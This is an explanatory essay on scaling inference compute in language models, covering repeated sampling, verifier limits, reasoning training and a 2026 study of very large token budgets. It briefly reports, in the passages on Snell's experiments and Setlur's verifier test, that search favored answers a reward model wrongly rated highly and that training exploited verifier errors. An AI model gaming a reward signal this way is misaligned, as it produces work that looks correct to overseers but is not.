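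Extra attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0 per cent for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. Brown and colleagues also compared the smaller and larger Llama models at equal inference compute, and the smaller one achieved higher coverage on three of the four sets. The exception was competitive programming, where fewer attempts with the larger model nearly always worked better.

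### Choosing a method for each question

While Brown and colleagues mostly varied the number of attempts, Snell and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They ran Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 MATH questions and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

Beam search did best on small budgets, but as the budget grew towards 256 attempts it often fell behind best-of-n. On easy questions, more search lowered the score because it favored solutions that the reward model rated highly but that were wrong, such as those padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on harder questions, though no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

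The best way to use revisions also depended on a question's difficulty. For easy questions, it was best to spend the whole budget on one chain of revisions, while for hard ones it was better to split the budget among several chains. By choosing the best mix for each difficulty level, Snell and colleagues matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 attempts instead of 256. But they did not count the 2,048 attempts used to judge each question's difficulty, so the method would save compute only if difficulty could be judged with far less of it.

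They also compared the small model with one that had 14 times as many parameters. Since a larger model costs more to train as well as to run, a developer who keeps the small one can spend the difference on inference. Using the approximations of 6ND for training and 2N per token for inference, the inference compute for each query can then rise by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where M is 14 and R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its life, divided by the number in its training data. With R = 0.16, each query can use about 258 times as much compute. With R = 22, which means heavy use, it can use only about 16 times as much.

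The small model with extra inference usually did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions or when expected use was light, but usually did worse on hard questions or when expected use was heavy. The comparison somewhat favours inference, because the larger model had more parameters but no more training data, which is not the best way to use pretraining compute.

A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the same 500 questions when it used a well-chosen method for spending extra inference compute. The best method again depended on the difficulty of the question, and also on the model and the reward model. Results this extreme are most likely when the small model already has the knowledge the questions require, as Snell and colleagues expected for high-school mathematics.

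### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Coverage is the score that a perfect verifier would achieve, and the methods available in practice for choosing an answer can fall far short of it. When Brown and colleagues increased the attempts per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They tried choosing the answer by majority vote, by reward model and by a combination of the two, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. Majority voting stops improving because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts can never be the most common one.

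Part of this gap could come from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, ten random guesses would include it 94 per cent of the time. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K. More than 90 per cent were sound, even on problems that the model rarely solved. On that benchmark, at least, most of the rare right answers were real solutions that a better verifier could have identified.

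Unit tests are better verifiers than votes, but they can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems checked had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. SWE-bench also takes its deciding tests from the fix that the software's developers eventually wrote, so someone working on an open issue doesn't have them yet.

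Tests that reject correct answers mostly waste attempts, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that accepting wrong answers does more harm. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability f. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability p/(p + f), and allowing more attempts cannot raise that probability. With f = 1 per cent, it is 91 per cent for a problem the model solves one time in ten, 50 per cent for one it solves one time in a hundred, and 9 per cent for one it solves one time in a thousand. Tests that are good enough for easy problems can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, which are the main reason to make thousands of attempts.

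Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them with much more thorough tests. Weaker models produced more false passes, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

The team also scored each correct solution as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even though compute was treated as free. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later passes are more likely to be false. When the penalty was low, two older model families benefited from many more attempts, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

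These experiments tested models from 2024 on short programs, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies in any field. Only a better verifier or a better model can raise it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid formal proofs, which removes the ceiling, so formal mathematics is one of the few areas where a system can usefully try again almost without limit.

Verification can also help during training. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained to imitate successful solutions with methods that use a signal of whether an answer is correct. It proves that the signal's advantage grows at least as fast as the square root of the token budget. The proof assumes that the training data grows with the budget and that the original model's solutions vary enough and are sometimes better than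 average. The paper's measure rewards speed as well as correctness, so the result does not translate directly into benchmark points.

In experiments on MATH, best-of-n with a trained verifier matched models trained by imitation while using an eighth of the inference compute. The experiments tested only budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and imitation did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little. In a simpler test, the verifier became less accurate as outputs grew longer, and training then favored outputs that exploited its errors. Verifiers may therefore need to improve as token budgets grow.

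### Eight models compared

Most of the experiments so far used models that had not learned to reason at length. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Six of the eight were reasoning models. The models generated more than 30 billion tokens on AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

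Agarwal and colleagues found that, with plenty of compute, majority voting over all the attempts worked best, while beam search stayed flat or got worse as it grew wider. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-235B scored 83.3 per cent with voting and 33.3 per cent with beam search, for about the same number of tokens. Their beam search kept the text to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. Snell and colleagues, who found beam search useful on harder questions, instead kept the steps that a reward model scored highest. The poor result is therefore not evidence against search with a good verifier.

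In the same comparison, longer reasoning did not always go with higher accuracy. On hard problems, DeepSeek's R1 was right 61 per cent of the time when its chain of thought was short and 48 per cent when it was long. Qwen3-32B did better with long chains on hard problems, scoring 45 per cent against 22 per cent with short ones, but it too did better with short chains on easy problems. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the form of reinforcement learning used to train each one. But a model may also write more because it is stuck, so these figures do not show that cutting a long chain short would improve the answer.

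The main results used only eight attempts per question, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the number of attempts grows by several orders of magnitude. Each half of AIME 2025 has 15 problems, so each problem is worth 6.7 points. The finding that voting works best is therefore compatible with the plateau that Brown and colleagues saw at around 100 attempts.

### Reading the o1 charts

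OpenAI published two charts with o1 that show accuracy on AIME rising in a roughly straight line, one as the compute used for reinforcement learning increases and the other as the compute used to answer increases.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) points out that the horizontal axis on these charts is logarithmic. Each equal step to the right multiplies the compute, so steady progress on the chart requires exponentially more of it. If each tenfold increase added 20 points, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take a thousand times as much compute. The axis has no numbers, so readers can't work out the actual multiple.

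Ord compares o1's curve with those of Brown and colleagues, who used brute force in the form of repeated attempts. Their curves also look nearly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent, so the shape of o1's curve alone doesn't show that o1 does anything cleverer. He guesses that it does, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop it otherwise, but he considers the published data weak evidence for this.

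The comparison understates o1's result in one respect, because the brute-force curves show coverage, while OpenAI's chart shows the accuracy of the answers o1 gave. On mathematics problems, coverage requires someone who already knows the answer to pick it out. Majority voting and reward models had failed to produce more correct answers beyond about 100 attempts, so a method that achieves logarithmic gains without outside help is an advance if those gains continue over a comparable range. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on the axis, so nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

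Ord would be more impressed by a steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, than by a curve that only moves to the left. Moving left lowers the cost of reaching each score by a constant factor. This is useful, but when costs grow exponentially, it adds only a few points.

His example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets chess programs skip lines of play that cannot affect their choice of move. It halves the exponent in the cost of the search, so 10,000 steps become about 100. If a reasoning method did the same for the benchmark in the table above, success rates would span two orders of magnitude instead of four, and each tenfold increase in compute would add as much as 50 points. A curve with a higher top would mean the system solves problems the old method never would have, as if a Pythia model had begun to solve programming problems.

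Human experts have one such steeper curve. In a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, they improved faster with extra time on machine-learning research tasks than any of the models, including an early version of o1. Ord suggests that developers plot their new models alongside human performance and brute force, or at least test old and new models at some of the same levels of compute. OpenAI did not do this even for o3, o1's successor. The first o3 results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI came from a version tuned for that benchmark and used much larger compute budgets than o1's. The published charts therefore do not show whether reasoning training made the curve steeper or only moved it to the left.

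## What reasoning training added

Most leading companies have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### How a reward for correct answers lengthens the reasoning

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to turn V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Software compared its mathematical answers with the known ones and ran its code through tests. The model earned rewards for correct results and for following a simple format that kept its reasoning separate from its answer. The reward didn't depend on how the model reasoned or how much it wrote.

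The training procedure then compares each attempt with its group of 16:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so reasoning training, like repeated sampling, needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

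Over 10,400 training steps and about 5 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often. A simple explanation is that the model is more likely to reach the right answer, and be rewarded, when it happens to check its work and fix an error, so training makes checking more common and responses longer.

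Some of this growth followed a change in the training settings, although DeepSeek presents it as spontaneous. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait", which DeepSeek treats as a sign of the model's development, became frequent only after about step 8,000.

Older models gained much less from extra thinking. According to Epoch AI, prompting the original GPT-4 to reason for longer soon stopped helping. People rarely publish their failed attempts and corrections, so the text such a model learned from probably held few examples of how to use thousands of tokens on one problem. Rewarding length alone doesn't teach a model how to do this either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding small models for longer answers to questions about images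 made their responses much longer but hardly changed their accuracy.

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model use its better existing ones more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on mathematics. They collected 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions and sorted them by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. In 12.7 per cent of its responses, it used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. That doesn't prove the strategy was new, because one that the original model used once in a hundred attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16.

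A model with fewer strategies may gain less from repeated sampling. Cheng and colleagues found that, in most of their comparisons, training raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Coverage could also rise where the original model rarely succeeded. On the BoxNet task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and coverage from 34 to 51 per cent. Reasoning training therefore often improves the results of one long attempt but reduces the potential of parallel scaling, which is worthwhile for most users because they have no reliable verifier.

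### The size of the step

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the compute at which this curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute used to train the model's non-reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as they would expect GPT-4o to score with nine times the training compute. Across three math and science benchmarks, the estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

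On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is about half the step from one GPT generation to the next. Reasoning training achieved that gain with probably less than 20 per cent more training compute, though the models also used many more tokens per answer. Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which models formed pairs. They may also have underestimated the gain. Later models in a family had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates how much the compute helped.

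The gains were uneven, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models had little advantage in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. Developers may have put less effort into such tasks, and it is harder to write a program that rewards a good story than one that checks a numerical answer.

Reasoning models have also improved faster than other models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress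 at the slower rate.

But the two trends cover different periods. Epoch AI ends the non-reasoning series with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and counts every later model as a reasoning model. The 14 points a year therefore include gains from everything else developers improved in that time, such as data, tools and pretraining. At OpenAI, pretraining probably contributed little before 2026, given how little its pretraining loss had changed, yet the company's score on the index rose from 142.7 with o1 in December 2024 to 153.3 with GPT-5.2 a year later.

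### How much of the gain comes from longer outputs

Ho and Berg attributed about half of the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. They measured the effect of training by turning off the new model's extended thinking. Even then, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer outputs.

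Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) used the same data to compare the models at equal output length. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens on a logarithmic axis, and they lay close to a straight line. He then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the same number of tokens. He credited this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer outputs.

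| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems modelled on AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer outputs took up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

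The 92 per cent is probably too high. The older model scored close to zero on the mock AIME, and a straight line can't continue below zero. An S-shaped curve would flatten out near zero, so training would account for more of the gain. Ord tried such curves and found that longer outputs still contributed much more than training did.

Ord's calculation assumes that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence for this is indirect. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic called the new model, without extended thinking, an "upgraded version" of the old one. If Anthropic also improved the pretraining, reinforcement learning contributed even less than the 4 to 9 points in the table, which, as Ord points out, would strengthen his conclusion.

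But the assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product, and Anthropic may already have used some reinforcement learning on it, in which case the comparison would miss whatever the older model had gained from that training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero avoids this problem because it started from a model that had only been pretrained. But its accuracy and response length rose together, and the published averages don't show how much of the accuracy gain came from longer responses.

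Even if the percentages are right, they don't show how well the older model would have done with more tokens and no new training. Models without reasoning training gained little from writing more, so most of the 28 points on MATH probably required both the training and the tokens. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made the longer chains of thought productive. His figures are more useful for estimating costs. A user who keeps outputs at the old length gets 6 of the 34 points, and has to pay for up to 30 times as many tokens per query to get the other 28.

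### The returns to more reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models received little reinforcement learning, and more of it might have raised their scores at every output length. Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that more reinforcement learning does raise scores this way, but at a poor rate.

He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The line on the training chart is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Matching the gain from 3 times as much inference compute takes about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute, and matching the gain from 100 times as much takes 10,000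 times.

OpenAI's later charts are roughly consistent with this. One from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude. Others show that o3, which had ten times as much of this training as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in training, but he has no separate evidence for that increase, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little support.

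The same charts support treating inference compute as a second way to scale. The newer model scores higher at any given number of tokens, and it still improves with more tokens. Over the range OpenAI tested, the gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute add to each other.

The poor rate mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small share of training compute. In Ord's example, o1's reinforcement learning used 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The tenfold increase for o3 then raised total training compute by only 9 per cent, for the same gain as tripling the number of reasoning tokens. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by 9.

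Ord therefore expected reinforcement learning to grow another 10 or 100 times beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive. A month earlier, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only one more tenfold increase. After that, gains from this approach would have to come mainly from longer reasoning.

He also estimated that a gain as large as a full GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He treated 1,000 times more inference as equal to 100 times more pretraining, then squared the 1,000, which magnifies any error in it. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, the 1,000 would be 225 and the million would be about 50,000. The million is therefore only a rough guess, though even 50,000 times as much would be far more than anyone could afford.

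Epoch AI agreed with much of this in its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), though it expects falling prices to ease the cost of long outputs. When a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, using that compute is often a more efficient way to improve results than further reinforcement learning. More training can also make new tasks possible, largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs. But Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers, and because training methods have probably improved since.

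A later version of the o1 charts, which Ord reproduces, resolves the objection about the axes. OpenAI added relative numbers to it, and both axes span a factor of 100. The shortage of data is a bigger problem, since all the training curves come from one company and one mathematics contest. A rise from 33 to 66 per cent over two orders of magnitude implies a factor of about 4,300, not 10,000, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400.

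Better algorithms could matter more than either, because doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000 to 100 and make reinforcement learning as productive as inference. Epoch AI cites Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, whose recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes and fitted the results with

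R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the success rate after training compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model makes half of its possible gain by C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain multiplies the compute by 16^(1/B), which is 256 when B is 0.5 and 16 when B is 1.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second. Training recipes differed in their performance ceilings as well as their efficiency. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

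These results support Epoch AI's view that the returns depend heavily on the method. But the runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its method compares with GRPO. The formula also implies that, for a given model and set of problems, the gains from reinforcement learning shrink towards zero as the success rate approaches the ceiling. A larger model had a higher ceiling in these experiments, so progress in reinforcement learning may still depend on progress in pretraining.

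### When reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI forecast when reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in o1, and released o3 only four months later. He reasoned that if this compute kept growing tenfold every few months, and had started less than three orders of magnitude below the largest runs, it would catch up within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute overall, which he put at about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

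You started from an uncertain estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20 per cent as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of pretraining. At that share, reinforcement learning compute could grow 27-fold before it equalled pretraining, instead of fivefold. But if it grows tenfold every four months, the difference delays that point by only about three months.

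The compute might also have stopped growing for other reasons. You warned that developers could run out of suitable problems, which must be difficult, varied and checkable, and that the experiments needed to find a good training method might cost far more than the final run.

At least one company seems to have reached the meeting point sooner than he expected. In July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 included a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close. Outsiders can't tell whether those three companies have reached it since, because they have no compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

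The slowdown that You thought might follow had not appeared by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5 on Epoch AI's index that June, in line with the trend of 14 points a year. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning was still improving models as much as before, because OpenAI's pretraining losses had begun to fall steeply by then. As You had also acknowledged, progress in reasoning models could continue after the growth in compute slowed if it came mostly from better data and algorithms.

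## Where the measured gains level off

In most of the experiments described so far, the model had no more than tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. Inference compute is a second way to scale AI only if the gains continue over a much wider range. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published measurements with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens.

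### What counts as a plateau

Whether a score has levelled off depends on how much growth one is willing to ignore. The Institute's researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure the growth that remains at the largest budget they tested:

remaining growth = (score at the largest budget − score at half that budget) / log₁₀ 2

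Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve has reached a plateau when this figure is below 1 percentage point. A model that scores 60.0 per cent with 5 million tokens and 60.6 per cent with 10 million is still gaining 2 points per tenfold increase. If it had scored 60.2 per cent with 10 million, its curve would have reached a plateau.

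The threshold is low for benchmarks of this size. On a set of 86 tasks with five runs each, a curve stays above it if just two of the 430 runs first succeed in the second half of the budget. On a set of 12 tasks, one such success in 60 runs adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. A curve that is "still rising" may therefore have little left to gain. A plateau on the smaller set means that no run first succeeded in the second half of the budget.

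A plateau can also come from the test set-up. A limit on time or the number of steps may stop a model that was still making progress, the software may handle the model's growing notes badly, or the model may have no chance to revise its answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat every plateau they found as a property of their procedure, and one that might shift under a different procedure.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

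The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Three were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and three were OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They worked on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many academic fields
- TerminalBench, tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer
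- SWE-Bench Pro, repairs and additions to real software
- HealthBench, medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria

Two more sets of cybersecurity tasks came from the Institute's earlier tests, with budgets of up to 50 million and 100 million tokens. Most models' scores on these tasks were still rising at the largest budget.

The researchers used the same simple method throughout. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary, so a run could go on far beyond the context length. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if a second model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Each model made five runs at each task without feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five with that feedback from the software.

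The table compares each benchmark's usual published budget with the largest budget in the study. The gains are averages over the six models and both kinds of run, with the study's error ranges. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
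|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large, but the error ranges are almost as large. With only 12 FrontierMath problems, a gain of 11.7 points equals 1.4 more problems solved.

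McFadyen and colleagues say that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, where growth is right at the threshold for a plateau. On TerminalBench, the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by little more than a third. All six models were still improving there at 10 million tokens, and their gain per tenfold increase in tokens was close to that on FrontierMath, though this rate is based on a short stretch of the curve. The plateau is clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens and 600 times as many added almost nothing.

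These token counts overstate the growth in compute. They include what a model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual limit of 250 steps comes to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. The models could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens in each call, so most of the 64,000 must be text they had already seen. An operator can store that text in processed form and reuse it with little additional compute.

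### Why most runs stopped early

Many of the models did not use their full token budgets. When models were not told whether their answers were correct, 92 to 100 per cent of runs on four of the benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, 34 per cent, used up all their tokens.

The flat curve on HealthBench therefore shows that the models soon ran out of different answers, not that they thought for 10 million tokens without improving. This may be a limit of the models, since a medical answer can depend on knowledge that reasoning can't supply. But it could also come from the method, which kept each model in one conversation where it could see its earlier answers.

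### The effect of "wrong, try again"

In every run, the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. Their scores are therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy of a single final answer, even when the model received no feedback.

Telling the model whether its answer was right raised some scores further. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than one answer added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 with it. A model told that its answer is wrong tries another instead of settling on the first. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have guessed its way through the options.

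Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where repeated submission raised the success rate by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. On the other three benchmarks, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Larger token budgets therefore help less on Humanity's Last Exam when the model gets no feedback. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 ± 12.3 points with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without it, or 8.2 and 4.4 points per tenfold increase. A user with an unsolved expert question has nobody to tell the model that its answer is wrong, so the lower figure is the relevant one, and even that assumes someone picks the right answer from the list. In programming and formal proof, tests or a proof checker can provide this feedback, so the higher kind of gain is more realistic.

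### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same data to compare serial and parallel scaling. With a fixed total number of tokens, they either gave all of them to one run or split them equally among ten independent runs, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
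| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

The first two columns use each benchmark's largest budget. Splitting the tokens among ten runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. On the three where it uses tools, one long run did better until the total budget was large enough for each of the ten runs to make progress. If setting up and testing a program takes a million tokens, ten runs that each stop at 500,000 will all end before finishing.

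The comparison favours the short runs in two ways. Although the budgets were equal, the single long run probably used less compute, because it usually stopped when the model began to repeat itself, leaving tokens unused. Starting afresh ten times avoids this problem. The ten runs also need a way to recognise which one succeeded.

Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably grading noise. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38, and the grading model's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. They argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many answers. That is true of an average, but with ten runs one upward error is enough for a success. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.20 would pass 23 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92 per cent of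 the time. The errors were partly shared between answers to the same question, which reduces the effect. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. This agrees with the earlier finding that reasoning training often improves a single long attempt and reduces the variety among repeated attempts.

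### Newer models and larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible reasons why later models scored higher. A later model might solve tasks that earlier ones never could (which the researchers call "reach"), solve the same tasks in fewer tokens, or solve them in more of its runs.

A task counted as within reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. The estimated share of such tasks rose on every benchmark between the oldest model and the newest, by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the increase was concentrated among the harder tasks. Newer models also solved tasks within reach more consistently, except on HealthBench.

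Token savings were less consistent. On tasks the models could solve, the newest model used about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The larger budgets helped because they gave better models time to finish harder tasks.

On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off before 10 million tokens, while later models generally kept improving. This suggests that gains from inference add to gains from training, since the newer models' curves would otherwise flatten sooner. Newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, with a rank correlation of 0.6 between release date and slope. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models started higher but climbed at about the same rate as older ones, with a correlation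 close to zero.

Six models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation of 0.6 in either direction would appear by chance about one time in seven. The FrontierMath problems are also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. Even so, better training did not make extra inference compute clearly less useful within a single run on any of the five benchmarks.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

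The Institute's researchers credited the best answer in each run, so their curves could never fall. When they scored only the first or the last answer, results dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach a correct answer but end with a wrong one within a single chain of thought. After each reasoning step, they stopped several models that work with images and forced an answer. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. On free-text questions, 24 per cent of responses reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one, compared with 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions.

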